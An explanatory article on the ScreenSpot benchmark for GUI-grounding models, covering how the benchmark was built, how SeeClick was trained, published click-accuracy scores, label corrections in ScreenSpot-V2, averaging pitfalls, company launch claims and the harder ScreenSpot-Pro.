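# ScreenSpot: a test of whether AI models can find the right place to click

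## What ScreenSpot asks of a model and how it was made

ScreenSpot is a public benchmark for AI models that operate computers and phones. It holds 1,272 short instructions, each with a screenshot and the position of the one on-screen element the instruction refers to. A model sees the instruction and the screenshot and must answer with the spot where it would click. Researchers at Nanjing University and Shanghai AI Laboratory released the benchmark in January 2024 along with SeeClick, their own model for operating devices from screenshots alone. Their paper, *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), describes both, and they presented it that August at ACL, a large computational linguistics conference.

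The benchmark is for people who build computer-use agents. These are AI systems that carry out tasks by clicking and typing in a device's graphical user interface (GUI), which includes its windows, buttons, icons and text. Most of the models it tests are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text that can include screen coordinates.

### One item and its score

A copy of the test items on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, includes the instruction "adjust the volume" with a Windows screenshot of 960 by 540 pixels. The answer is a bounding box, the rectangle that an annotator drew around the correct element, stored as the four numbers 913, 504, 30 and 36. These are the left edge, top edge, width and height, according to Voxel51's *Dataset Card for ScreenSpot*. The volume icon therefore runs from 913 to 943 across and from 504 to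 540 down, in the bottom right corner of the screen.

A model that answers (928, 522) gets the item right because the point lies inside the box. A model that answers (950, 522), seven pixels past the right edge, gets no credit, however close the miss. The benchmark's measure, click accuracy, is the share of items on which the predicted point falls inside the bounding box.

An item's difficulty depends a good deal on the size of its target box. The volume icon covers about 0.2% of its screenshot. Among the first hundred items, the smallest target is the 17-by-17-pixel square for "fill in red", which covers less than 0.06% of its screenshot, while the target for "choose the pig" covers nearly a fifth. The average across the whole benchmark is 2.01%, according to *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025), which introduced a harder test with targets averaging 0.07%. A program that clicked at random, with every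 pixel equally likely, would therefore get about 2% of ScreenSpot's items right, which provides a baseline for judging scores.

### Why work from screenshots

ScreenSpot measures GUI grounding, the ability to locate, on a screenshot, the element that an instruction refers to. The model receives a screenshot, s, and a description of an element in words, x, and must predict the element's location, y, as either a point or a box. Cheng and colleagues wrote this as a conditional probability, p(y | s, x).

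Most agents in early 2024 read structured text that describes the interface, such as the HTML code behind a web page, and picked an element from it. They did not need to know where a button was on the screen, because they could refer to it by its place in the code.

Cheng and colleagues saw three problems with relying on structured text. It is often unavailable, especially on iOS and in desktop applications. When available, it is long, which makes it an inefficient input for a language model, and it omits layout, images and icons. It also comes in several formats (HTML for web pages, "view hierarchies" for Android apps), so developers have to define what the agent reads and which actions it can take separately for each format. A screenshot avoids these problems because every device with a display can supply one and people already work from the same image.

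The drawback is that the agent must now find things by sight. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that predicting coordinates is much harder than choosing from a list of HTML candidates. The ability to locate objects in photographs did not simply transfer to screenshots, because screenshots are dense with small text and icons. Few researchers had measured the problem, and the team said existing work relied largely on one set of Android screens collected in 2017. *GUI-Actor* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, credits ScreenSpot as the first benchmark specifically for GUI grounding.

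### How the team built the test

Four master's or doctoral students in computer science annotated the data. Each covered assigned types of interface, such as iOS, Windows or the web. They took screenshots during routine use, drew boxes around clickable regions that people use often, and wrote an English command for each box. All the interfaces were in English, and the team removed personal information afterwards.

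The annotators chose common apps and operations for mobile and desktop. The web pages came from WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing web agents, and cover development, shopping, forum and tool sites. The team captured new screens by hand partly because it wanted ones that no existing training set contained.

The commands are short and a little uneven. Some are instructions ("add this page to favourites"), some only name a thing ("help menu", "number 5"), and a few contain mistakes ("chech visibility", "multiplicate"). Some of the labels were also wrong, and a corrected version, ScreenSpot-V2, followed in October 2024.

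*Iris* (2024), a paper on a successor to SeeClick, reports a total of 610 screenshots, or about two instructions per screenshot. Of the 1,272 instructions, 502 are for mobile, 334 for desktop and 436 for the web. Each target is also labeled as either text, meaning it has readable words on it, or icon/widget, meaning it is an icon or control without them. The three platforms and two element types give six categories, and papers usually report a score for each.

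The sizes of the six categories matter for any average over them. *GUI-Reflection* (2025) lists scores to two decimals, and these fit a split of 273 text elements and 229 icons on mobile, 194 and 140 on desktop, and 230 and 206 on the web. For example, one model scored 92.67% on mobile text, which is 253 items out of 273, and 74.67% on mobile icons, or 171 out of 229. Its other four scores also correspond to whole numbers of items. On these counts, ScreenSpot has 697 text elements and 575 icons, and desktop icons, the smallest category, make up 11% of the test.

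### Training SeeClick

SeeClick began as Qwen-VL, an open vision-language model with 9.6 billion parameters that could already locate objects in ordinary pictures. The team trained it further on about a million examples, roughly six in seven of which involved screens.

The web examples came from about 300,000 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A grounding example needs an element's position and some words that describe it. HTML code contains both, so the team could collect examples automatically. It took elements with visible text or a "title" attribute, the short description that pops up when the cursor rests on an element. The pop-up descriptions were valuable because they describe icons that have no visible text. For mobile screens, the team used an existing dataset in which people had written captions for buttons and other controls. Each caption became an instruction,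 with the control as its answer.

In about 545,000 of the million training examples, SeeClick was given a description and had to predict a point. In another 110,000 it had to predict a box, and in others it was given a location and had to produce its text. About 145,000 general examples of conversation and reasoning about images were included to preserve the model's broader abilities. The training data contained no desktop programs or iOS screens, both of which appear in the test.

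Some earlier models divided the image into 1,000 bins and added a special vocabulary item for each, but Cheng and colleagues had SeeClick write coordinates as ordinary text. When asked where to click to view a singer's new album, for example, the model should produce "click (0.49, 0.40)", meaning 49% of the way across the image and 40% of the way down. Training works as it does for any language model, by penalising the output to the extent that it departs from the correct string. On the project's code page, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *SeeClick* (2024), the sample answer to "add an event" is (0.17,0.06) and the answer to "search for events" is (0.82,0.06), which is farther right at the same height.

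Training took about 24 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors, a small amount of computation even then. The team used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They applied it to both the part of the model that processes images and the part that produces text.

Two features of this design limit how precisely SeeClick can aim. First, it shrinks every screenshot to 448 by 448 pixels. Screenshots in ScreenSpot-V2 average 1725 by 1657 pixels, according to *FocusUI* (2026), so a typical image keeps about one pixel in fourteen. The red square from the Windows example shrinks from 17 by 17 pixels to roughly 8 by 14. Second, SeeClick rounds coordinates to two decimals, so on a screen 960 pixels wide it can place a point only in steps of 9.6 pixels. Just one horizontal value, 0.64, falls inside the red square, and 0.63 misses it by a fifth of a pixel.

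### The January 2024 results

Cheng and colleagues compared SeeClick with three general models and two models that other groups had trained for GUI work, Fuyu and CogAgent. The table below shows the number of items in each category in the second column and click accuracy in percent for each model.

| Category | Items | Qwen-VL | MiniGPT-v2 | GPT-4V | Fuyu | CogAgent | SeeClick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
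| Mobile text | 273 | 9.5 | 8.4 | 22.6 | 41.0 | 67.0 | 78.0 |
| Mobile icon | 229 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 24.5 | 1.3 | 24.0 | 52.0 |
| Desktop text | 194 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 20.2 | 33.0 | 74.2 | 72.2 |
| Desktop icon | 140 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 11.8 | 3.6 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| Web text | 230 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 33.9 | 70.4 | 55.7 |
| Web icon | 206 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 28.6 | 32.5 |
| Average | 1,272 in all | 5.2 | 5.7 | 16.2 | 19.5 | 47.4 | 53.4 |

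Scores have since risen, and by August 2026 the method in *GUI-Lens* (2026) averaged 96.8% on ScreenSpot-V2. But the table still shows what the benchmark was built to detect. Qwen-VL, which could locate objects in photographs, did little better on screens than random clicking would. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for images and text, missed five targets out of six. After a day of extra training, the same Qwen-VL, renamed SeeClick, hit more than half of the targets.

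The last row is the unweighted mean of the six category scores. Dividing the number of correct items by the total number of items would instead give an average of 55.7% for SeeClick and 49.6% for CogAgent. SeeClick leads by about six points on both averages.

Icons were much harder than text for nearly every model. Fuyu had the most extreme gap, scoring 41.0% on mobile text and 1.3% on mobile icons, about three icons out of 229. A model can find a text element by matching words in the instruction to words on the screen, but to find an icon it has to connect an instruction like "adjust the volume" with a drawing of a loudspeaker. GPT-4V was the exception, and only on mobile, where it did slightly better on icons than on text.

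CogAgent beat SeeClick by two points on desktop text and by almost fifteen on web text. The percentages imply that CogAgent found 489 text elements in total and SeeClick found 481, so SeeClick's overall lead comes entirely from icons, of which it found 228 to CogAgent's 142. This is consistent with the team's effort to collect descriptions for elements without words, although the experiment did not isolate this cause.

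Cheng and colleagues suggested that CogAgent may have done better than SeeClick on text because SeeClick used lower-resolution images and a much smaller training set. *Iris* lists 140 million GUI annotations for CogAgent and 850,000 for SeeClick. Later results in *Iris* suggest that resolution matters a good deal. Its developers started from the same Qwen-VL model and the same annotated data as SeeClick, but they cropped the dense regions of each screenshot instead of shrinking the whole image. This version reached 64.7%, eleven points above SeeClick, before any further training on data that the model labelled itself. The final Iris model scored 82.6% on web text, compared with CogAgent's 70.4%, using no more human-annotated data than SeeClick.

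Test conditions differed slightly between models. The team prompted each model as its developers recommended, and if a model returned a box, they counted the box's centre as its click. SeeClick could return either points or boxes, and the team used points in the final evaluation because they had scored slightly better. That gain is too small to explain SeeClick's lead of six percentage points over CogAgent or its larger lead over GPT-4V.

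Cheng and colleagues also measured how far SeeClick's clicks fell from the centres of the targets. Because most of the wrong clicks landed close to the correct box, they concluded that the model usually recognised the target but pointed to it imprecisely. This is plausible for a model that works from shrunken images, but controls sit side by side in toolbars and window corners, so a near miss may also come from choosing the neighbouring button. The difference hardly matters to a user, since a click one button away from "minimize" can close the window either way. Click accuracy counts both errors as misses.

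### What the format leaves out

A ScreenSpot answer is a single location, so the benchmark cannot test dragging, which needs a start and an end, or distinguish a double click from a single click. SeeClick did not support dragging or double-clicking either.

ScreenSpot tests single clicks, not typing or sequences of steps. For "input a url", the correct answer is a click on the address bar. "Copy the file" would take most people several actions, but in ScreenSpot the correct answer is one click inside one box. Each item ends after one click and the screen never changes, so a model does not have to plan, notice a failed click or recover from one. Cheng and colleagues ran SeeClick on three other benchmarks to study longer tasks.

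Every instruction also has a target on the screen, because the annotators drew the box first and then wrote a command to fit it. A model that always clicks somewhere is therefore not penalized for doing so. Some later datasets include instructions with no target. In ScreenRef, a collection described in *GroundGUI* (2026), 3.5% of all items and 5.2% of those on desktop screens have no target and call for a refusal.

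## Scores in research papers and the errors found in the labels

SeeClick's 53.4% was the best score on ScreenSpot in January 2024. That October, two models with 7 billion parameters passed it. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported 73.3% for UGround, a model from Ohio State University and the company Orby AI. *OS-ATLAS* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported 82.5% for OS-Atlas-Base-7B. Several of ScreenSpot's makers worked on *OS-ATLAS*, which also introduced the corrected edition, ScreenSpot-V2. In January 2025, ByteDance's UI-TARS reached 89.5% on the original and 91.6% on V2 (*UI-TARS*, 2025).

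The highest scores since then are on V2. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported 96.5% for an Alibaba model that December, and GUI-Lens reached 96.8% in August 2026.

ScreenSpot has 1,272 items, so small differences between scores may be due to chance. If a model gets a share p of n items right, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 95% on ScreenSpot, the margin is 1.2 points either way, or about 15 items. For a score of 90% on the 140 desktop icons, it is 5 points. The true margins are probably a little wider, because about two items share each screenshot and a model that misreads a screen may miss both.

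The table gives published scores in percent. The last four rows come from the report by Zhou and colleagues. They tested the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL themselves and took the GTA1 and UI-Venus scores from other teams.

| Date | Model | Parameters (billions) | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | SeeClick | 9.6 | 53.4 | – |
| October 2024 | UGround | 7 | 73.3 | – |
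| October 2024 | OS-Atlas-Base | 7 | 82.5 | 84.1 |
| January 2025 | UI-TARS | 7 | 89.5 | 91.6 |
| January 2025 | UI-TARS | 72 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| 2025 | GTA1 | 32 | – | 95.2 |
| 2025 | UI-Venus | 72 | – | 95.3 |
| 2025 | Qwen3-VL | 32 | – | 93.0 |
| December 2025 | MAI-UI | 32 | – | 96.5 |

MAI-UI got 15 more items right than UI-Venus, which is too small a difference to show which model is better from the totals alone. Comparing the models item by item would be a more sensitive test, but it requires each model's individual answers.

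The benchmark is close to saturation, the point at which top scores no longer separate strong models. Signs of this appeared by January 2025, when the 72-billion-parameter UI-TARS did slightly worse than the 7-billion one on both editions but better on the harder ScreenSpot-Pro. Its developers concluded that the two easier tests "may not be sufficiently robust" to measure larger models. *GroundAnything* (September 2026) reported a new method that raised its base model's V2 score from 94.9% to 95.6%, a gain of nine items. The method added 6.6 points on OSWorld-G, another grounding test.

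### What raised the scores

More training data helped. SeeClick learned from about a million examples, UGround from 10 million elements and OS-Atlas from more than 13 million. But the amount of data doesn't fully explain the gains. UGround beat SeeClick by more than ten points when trained on only about 600,000 elements from 50,000 web screenshots, and adding data helped less after 100,000 screenshots. Gou and colleagues credit the quality of their descriptions. SeeClick's web examples relied on visible text and pop-up labels. The UGround team also had a vision-language model describe elements, and wrote rules that described them by position. A single heart icon could therefore be described as a "hollow heart button", the button below a Pokémon shirt, or the way to mark that shirt as a favourite. UGround also had a different base model and sharper images than SeeClick, so better descriptions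 can't explain the whole difference.

The two October teams disagreed about whether web pages alone were enough for training. Wu and colleagues built tools to collect screens from Windows, macOS, Linux and Android. When they trained a smaller OS-Atlas on web data only, its accuracy on mobile text fell from 85.7% to 17.6%. A version of UGround trained only on web pages scored 89.0% on mobile text when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote the instructions. One possible reason for the difference is the shape of the images. Gou and colleagues captured web pages in both portrait and landscape, while Wu and colleagues cut theirs into landscape screens of 1920 by 1080 pixels. Neither team tested this explanation, and the base models also differed.

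Better base models made a large difference, and the evidence for this is cleaner. Gou and colleagues later trained new versions of UGround on the same mix of data but started from Qwen2-VL, a newer open model. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 86.3%, up from 73.3% for the original, and even the 2-billion-parameter version beat the original, at 77.7%. Before any such training, Qwen2-VL scored about 43% in a test by Wu and colleagues, compared with 5.2% for the older Qwen-VL, from which SeeClick began.

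Sharper images also helped newer models. SeeClick takes each screenshot at 448 by 448 pixels, while UGround accepts up to 1,344 by 1,344, nine times as many. Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, reduced the V2 screenshots to SeeClick's pixel count and tested newer models on them. OS-Atlas-Base-7B dropped from 82.3% to 44.9%, below the 52.1% that SeeClick scored in their tests. The Qwen2-VL version of UGround dropped from 86.8% to 70.2%. Both models were trained on larger images, so a model trained on small ones would probably lose less. Still, much of OS-Atlas's advantage over SeeClick depends on detail that is missing from SeeClick's smaller images.

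From 2025, developers added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Zhou and colleagues gave MAI-UI a reward of 1 when its click fell inside the target box and 0 when it fell outside, plus a separate reward for answering in the right format. The click reward matches ScreenSpot's scoring rule. SeeClick's training compared text strings, so it could penalise even a click that landed on the button.

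GTA1-7B gives a rough idea of how much reinforcement learning helps. Its developers trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a later UI-TARS model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct clicks. The V2 score rose from 89.7% to 92.4%, according to figures that Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) compiled in *GUI-Perturbed*. Small models can now do well too. *GUI-Eyes* (2026) reports 87.8% on the original test for a model with 3 billion parameters, a third of SeeClick's size.

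### Icons still lag

Scores rose most on desktop icons, where they had started lowest. SeeClick found 30.0% of them, OS-Atlas-Base-7B 62.9% and the smaller UI-TARS 85.7%. On V2, MAI-UI found 93.6% of desktop icons, compared with 99.5% of desktop text.

Most of the items that the best models still miss are icons. The percentages that Wu and colleagues published for V2 are consistent with 718 text elements and 554 icons, compared with 697 and 575 in the original. By the V2 counts, MAI-UI missed 45 items, 35 of them icons.

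Some icons have meanings that a model cannot work out from the picture. Gou and colleagues cite a stylised dollar sign for the payment app Zelle and two cartoon people for the contact list in Microsoft Outlook. Training on web data teaches a model common symbols, such as a clock for alarms, but it can recognise the rare ones only if it has been given examples or descriptions of them.

### The label audit

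While reviewing their model's errors, Wu and colleagues noticed that some of the fault lay with the test. They describe four kinds of problem:

- Some instructions had spelling mistakes or named elements that were not in the screenshot.
- Some were ambiguous, with several valid targets of which only one counted.
- Some questions were very similar to one another.
- Some bounding boxes were wrong.

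They replaced bad questions with new ones, redrew wrong boxes, and turned instructions that only described an element into natural commands. They changed 144 of the 1,272 items, or 11.3%. The web had the highest share of changed items, with 63 of 436, followed by mobile with 53 of 502 and desktop with 28 of 334. The total stayed at 1,272, although *GUI-Libra* (2026) counts 1,269 items in V2.

Wu and colleagues call the 11.3% "incorrect samples", which is a little too strong, because a question can have the right answer even if it resembles another one or its instruction is awkwardly worded. The figure is better read as the share of items they edited.

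For the same reason, a model can score above 88.7% on the original test, even though Wu and colleagues left only that share of the items unchanged. It can understand a misspelled instruction, happen to pick the one target that counts, or click where a badly drawn box overlaps the right button. Several models have passed 88.7%. The smaller UI-TARS got 1,138 items right, ten more than the 1,128 unchanged items, so it must have hit at least ten of the items that were later changed. In November 2026, *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* reported 91.1% on the original test for Qwen3-VL with a method that picks out parts of the screenshot to inspect.

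The corrections changed scores only modestly. OS-Atlas-Base-7B rose from 82.5% to 84.1%, a net gain of 21 items. UI-TARS gained about two points at both sizes, and Qwen3-VL with the inspection method gained 3.2. SeeClick did not improve, with 55.7% on the original and 55.0% on V2, going by Zhao and colleagues' category scores. This makes sense, since fixing a label helps only a model that can find the target. Because strong models score a few points higher on V2 than on the original, scores from the two editions don't belong in one ranking.

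A human score would help to show how many errors remain in the labels, because careful people should miss few items on a clean test. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues lists one in their ScreenSpot results. Without it, it is hard to tell whether models lose the last three or four points on V2 because they are weak or because the questions are bad.

### Two ways to average

Papers also differ in which average they report, often without specifying it. They use either the unweighted average of the six category scores or the item-weighted average, which is the share of all items a model gets right. The item-weighted average is usually higher because ScreenSpot has more text than icons and relatively few desktop icons.

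The October 2024 results table in *OS-ATLAS* mixes two kinds of average. SeeClick's 53.4% is an unweighted average of the category scores, while OS-Atlas-Base-7B's 82.47% is weighted by the number of items in each category. The calculation below uses the table's category scores and the category sizes of the original test.

| Category | Items | OS-Atlas-Base-7B, % | Correct items |
|---|---|---|---|
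| Mobile text | 273 | 93.04 | 254 |
| Mobile icon | 229 | 72.93 | 167 |
| Desktop text | 194 | 91.75 | 178 |
| Desktop icon | 140 | 62.86 | 88 |
| Web text | 230 | 90.87 | 209 |
| Web icon | 206 | 74.27 | 153 |

OS-Atlas's correct items add up to 1,049 of 1,272, or 82.47%, and the unweighted mean of its six percentages is 80.95%. For SeeClick, the figures are 55.7% and 53.4%. OS-Atlas leads by about 27 points on either measure, not the 29 points between the averages in the table. Its lead over UGround is 8.3 points weighted by item and 7.6 unweighted, down from 9.2 in the table. A later revision of the table uses item-weighted averages throughout.

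The difference between item-weighted and unweighted averages matters more when models have similar scores. The 72-billion-parameter UGround has a published score of 89.4%, just behind the smaller UI-TARS at 89.5%, but the UGround figure is unweighted and the UI-TARS figure is item-weighted. When both scores are calculated the same way, UGround is slightly ahead, by 89.7% to 89.5% with item weighting and by 89.4% to 89.1% without it. Both gaps are within the margin of error, so the two models can be considered tied.

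Differences in averaging can also make a successful replication look like a failed one. Zhao and colleagues reported a score of 82.3% for OS-Atlas-Base-7B on V2, while its developers, Wu and colleagues, had reported 84.1%. Zhao and colleagues used an unweighted average, but they found 1,068 correct clicks, almost the same as the developers' 1,070. *UItron* (2025) avoids the problem by stating that its ScreenSpot average is "micro accuracy", meaning it is weighted by item.

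### Adding a planner

Some scores come from two models working together. A planner, usually GPT-4o, looks at the screenshot and rewrites the instruction in more detail, and the grounding model then looks for what the planner described. For example, "Close" might become "the X button in the top right corner of the window".

With GPT-4o as planner, OS-Atlas-Base-7B rose from 82.5% to 85.1% on the original test, a gain of 34 correct items, 31 of them icons. This fits the idea that a planner helps mainly by describing icons' appearance. The original UGround gained more, rising from 73.3% to 81.4%.

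The planner lowered the scores of stronger grounding models. The 7-billion-parameter UGround based on Qwen2-VL fell from 86.3% to 84.0%, and the 72-billion-parameter version fell from 89.4% to 84.5%. If the planner describes the wrong button, a good grounding model will click it. Gou and colleagues reviewed 60 failures from each platform with the original UGround and excluded those caused by bad labels. The planner caused 53.5% of the remaining failures on desktop, 72.3% on mobile and 81.8% on the web.

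The result also depends on how a team sets up the planner. Gou and colleagues found that SeeClick with GPT-4o scored 52.3%, one point lower than SeeClick alone. Wu and colleagues' category scores for the same pair average 60.5% (also unweighted), seven points higher than SeeClick alone. Differences in the prompts to GPT-4o are a likely cause.

Scores with a planner should not be compared directly with scores without one, but papers sometimes do this. The text of *UI-TARS* compares its model's 91.6% on V2 with 87.1% for OS-Atlas, which used GPT-4o as a planner. OS-Atlas alone scored 84.1%, so UI-TARS led by 7.5 points, not 4.5, when neither model used a planner.

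### Contamination

ScreenSpot's questions and answers are public, so later models may have trained on them. Wave-UI, a public collection of training data for GUI models, contained ScreenSpot entries, which Wu and colleagues removed before using the collection for OS-Atlas. Any team that used Wave-UI without removing those entries would have trained its model on part of the test.

*Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) describes a method that deliberately adapts a model to each benchmark using all of its screenshots and instructions, but not the answers. This is a legitimate way to study adaptation, but the resulting score doesn't show how well the model does on screens it has never seen.

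Some evidence suggests that high scores are not mainly due to memorisation. Wang and colleagues tested three models on 390 steps from Mind2Web, a separate collection of web tasks, using instructions that named the target directly. All three scored within two points of their published V2 results. But Mind2Web is also public, and the first UI-TARS models trained on data from it, so this evidence is weak.

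### Reworded instructions and altered screenshots

The same three models did much worse when Wang and colleagues reworded the instructions to locate the target by a neighbour, as in "click on the button above 'Email'", instead of naming it. A person checked that each instruction still had only one right answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | ScreenSpot-V2 | Target named directly | Target located by a neighbour |
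|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.8 | 86.9 | 45.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 89.7 | 91.0 | 35.0 |
| GTA1-7B | 92.4 | 92.8 | 65.8 |

The three models score within four points of each other on V2 but are 31 points apart on the reworded instructions. On the reworded instructions, UI-TARS-1.5 did worse than Qwen2.5-VL, the general model it is based on, despite heavy training on screens. That training seems to have improved its ability to match names to buttons but weakened its reasoning about layout. GTA1's better result suggests that reinforcement learning restored some of that reasoning, although its training data also differed.

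Changes to the screen had smaller effects. Setting the browser zoom to 70% lowered the models' scores by between 3 and 8 points. Wang and colleagues think this suggests that models memorise where things usually are, and they saw some models click where the target had been before the zoom. But zooming out also halves the area of every target, which would make the test harder for any model.

New colours, button styles and button orders barely changed the average scores. About 15% of predictions switched between hit and miss, but the averages held because nearly equal numbers switched each way. Zhao and colleagues found a similar tolerance when they added blur and random noise to ScreenSpot-V2's own screenshots and altered their colours and contrast. The largest drop was 5.3 points, for OS-Atlas-Base-7B on blurred images.

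## Scores in company launches of computer-use agents

Companies have also quoted ScreenSpot scores when launching products. Outsiders can usually download a research model and repeat the test, but most commercial models are closed, and the company chooses which results to publish. Amazon's launch of Nova Act in March 2025 shows how much those choices matter.

Amazon released Nova Act, a model trained to act inside a web browser, to developers as a research preview. In the announcement, Amazon compared it with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and with CUA, the OpenAI model behind the Operator agent. The scores below are in percent.

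| Test | Nova Act | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot, web text | 93.9 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| ScreenSpot, web icons | 87.9 | 85.4 | 80.6 |
| GroundUI Web | 80.5 | 82.5 | 82.3 |

Amazon claimed "best-in-class performance" for Nova Act on tests including ScreenSpot and GroundUI Web, another test of interacting with elements on web pages. Nova Act came first on ScreenSpot, with a small lead over Claude, but last of the three on GroundUI Web, so the claim is wrong for that test.

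### How large Nova Act's lead was

Each of Amazon's six ScreenSpot scores corresponds to a whole number of the benchmark's 230 web text elements or 206 web icons. By these counts, Nova Act found nine more text elements than Claude (216 to 207) and five more icons (181 to 176).

One way to check whether chance could explain the text lead is to treat the two scores as independent samples. The standard error of the difference is then

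√(0.939 × 0.061/230 + 0.900 × 0.100/230) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 points. The lead of 3.9 points is about one and a half standard errors, short of the usual threshold of two. Adding the icons doesn't help much. Over all 436 web items, Nova Act leads Claude by 91.1% to 87.8%, which is again about one and a half standard errors. Its lead over CUA is 28 items, or nearly three standard errors, and is unlikely to be luck.

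This calculation ignores that both models answered the same questions. A better test would look only at the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. Nova Act missed 14 text elements and Claude missed 23. If Claude missed all 14 that Nova Act missed, the models disagreed on just nine items and Nova Act got all nine right, a split that would happen by chance about once in 250 tries. If Claude got all 14 right, the disagreements split 23 to 14 in Nova Act's favor, which could easily happen by chance. Amazon's totals fit both cases, so telling them apart would require the item-by-item answers.

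The prompts add more uncertainty. Amazon tested its competitors' models itself through their public programming interfaces, mostly with simple prompts such as "click on" followed by the element. It reported that the other prompts it tried did no better, but said more work on the prompts might help. The "click on" wording doesn't suit some ScreenSpot instructions. Amazon's example of an icon item is the question "how many stars does this GitHub repo have?", which a general model might try to answer instead of clicking.

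Amazon left out ScreenSpot's mobile and desktop items, which is reasonable for a model that works only in a browser. Nova Act's scores can therefore be compared with the web scores of research models, but not with averages for the whole benchmark. OS-Atlas-Base-7B, released five months earlier, found 209 web text elements, two more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 153 web icons. Nova Act's advantage over OS-Atlas-Base-7B was mostly in icons.

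### Why Amazon tested single actions

Amazon said that the best models at the time completed 30% to 60% of tasks in web browsers. It argued that agents with such success rates need constant supervision, and that small, reliable steps would serve developers better. Its software let developers break a job into commands, such as searching or checking out, and add detailed instructions ("don't accept the insurance upsell"). In one demonstration, an agent ordered a salad for delivery every Tuesday without supervision.

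Some arithmetic supports the argument. If a task takes ten clicks, each click succeeds independently, and the agent cannot recover from a miss, then an agent that clicks correctly 90% of the time finishes 35% of its tasks. At 93.9%, Nova Act's score, it finishes 53%. On the same assumptions, that score is still too low for unsupervised work of this kind, since finishing 90% of tasks would take about 99% accuracy per click. These figures are only a rough guide, because real agents can sometimes notice a mistake and try again, and many of their clicks are easier than ScreenSpot's.

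Amazon also said it had aimed for scores above 90% on its internal tests of date pickers, drop-down menus and pop-ups, which it said cause errors in other models. Outsiders could not check those results. The ScreenSpot scores were also "measured internally", but the questions are public, so anyone with access to the three models could rerun the test.

### Project Mariner and launches with whole-task scores

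In December 2024, three months before Amazon reported its ScreenSpot score, Google reported one for Project Mariner, a new prototype agent that works in the Chrome browser. AI Agent Index's *Mariner*, an entry in an MIT-hosted catalogue of agents, and Educative's *What is Google's Project Mariner?* both list the score as 84%. The margin of error is about two points, so Mariner was level with the much smaller OS-Atlas-Base-7B, which had scored 82.5% in October.

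Neither listing breaks the score down by category, and neither shows which average Google used or whether a planner rewrote the instructions first. The choice of average and the use of a planner could each shift the score by more than a point.

In its main announcement, *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Google instead highlighted that Mariner had completed 83.5% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark in which agents carry out whole tasks on real websites. The similarity to the ScreenSpot score is a coincidence, since ScreenSpot counts clicks and WebVoyager counts finished tasks. The AI Agent Index lists 90.5% on WebVoyager, probably from another setup, because Google specified that its 83.5% was for a single agent. A later version of Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* page has no benchmark scores.

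Google continued to emphasise whole tasks when it launched Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in October 2025. The model scored 88.9% on WebVoyager and 69.7% on AndroidWorld, which tests tasks in Android apps, according to AI News Today's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use* (2025). A buyer can interpret such scores more directly than a click score, but they don't show whether a failure came from bad planning or a missed button.

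### ScreenSpot-Pro

By the end of 2025, companies that still reported grounding scores could use a harder test, ScreenSpot-Pro. Researchers at the National University of Singapore, East China Normal University and Hong Kong Baptist University released it in January 2025. They objected that ScreenSpot's screenshots were often cropped to part of the screen and that its apps were simpler than the software many people use at work.

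ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot. They come from 23 professional applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD, MATLAB and Excel, and from the everyday functions of Windows, macOS and Linux. About 62% of the targets are text elements. A target counts as an icon only if it has no text label, which is a stricter rule than ScreenSpot's.

The annotators had at least five years of experience with the software they covered. They did their normal work with a capture program running in the background. When they pressed a shortcut key, the program froze the screen as an image, and they drew the box and wrote the instruction on the spot. At least two annotators then reviewed each item to confirm that the instruction had only one right answer and that the box fitted the clickable area.

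The researchers favoured screens with more than 1920 by 1080 pixels and turned off the display scaling that enlarges buttons and text. If an annotator used two monitors, the screenshot covered both. The average target takes up 0.07% of the image. That is about 12 pixels square in the shrunken images SeeClick uses, compared with about 64 pixels square for ScreenSpot's average target. A program clicking at random would get about one of the 1,581 items right.

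The first results were poor. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the ScreenSpot scores weighted by item to match the others.

| Model | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-Pro | Pro, text only | Pro, icons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 82.5 | 18.9 | 28.1 | 4.0 |
| UGround-7B | 74.1 | 16.5 | 25.0 | 2.8 |
| SeeClick | 55.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| CogAgent | 49.6 | 7.7 | 12.0 | 0.8 |

SeeClick had beaten CogAgent on ScreenSpot but fell well behind it on ScreenSpot-Pro, probably because of its smaller input images. GPT-4o scored 0.8%. OS-Atlas-7B, the best model, found only about 24 of roughly 600 icons. According to the *ScreenSpot-Pro* paper, professional icons are hard partly because they rarely appear in the web data many models are trained on, and partly because the software is designed for users who already know them.

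Every item also has a Chinese version of its instruction. With the Chinese instructions, UGround's score fell by more than half, to 7.7%, while OS-Atlas-7B's fell by only two points.

### Looking twice

Much of the difficulty came from the size of the images. The ScreenSpot-Pro team showed this by having OS-Atlas-7B try again on a smaller part of the image. In the simplest version, the model made a first guess, then answered again from a crop of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels around that guess. Accuracy rose from 18.9% to 40.2% with no extra training. The team chose the crop size by testing four sizes on the benchmark itself, which may inflate the result a little, but even the worst size reached 25.1%.

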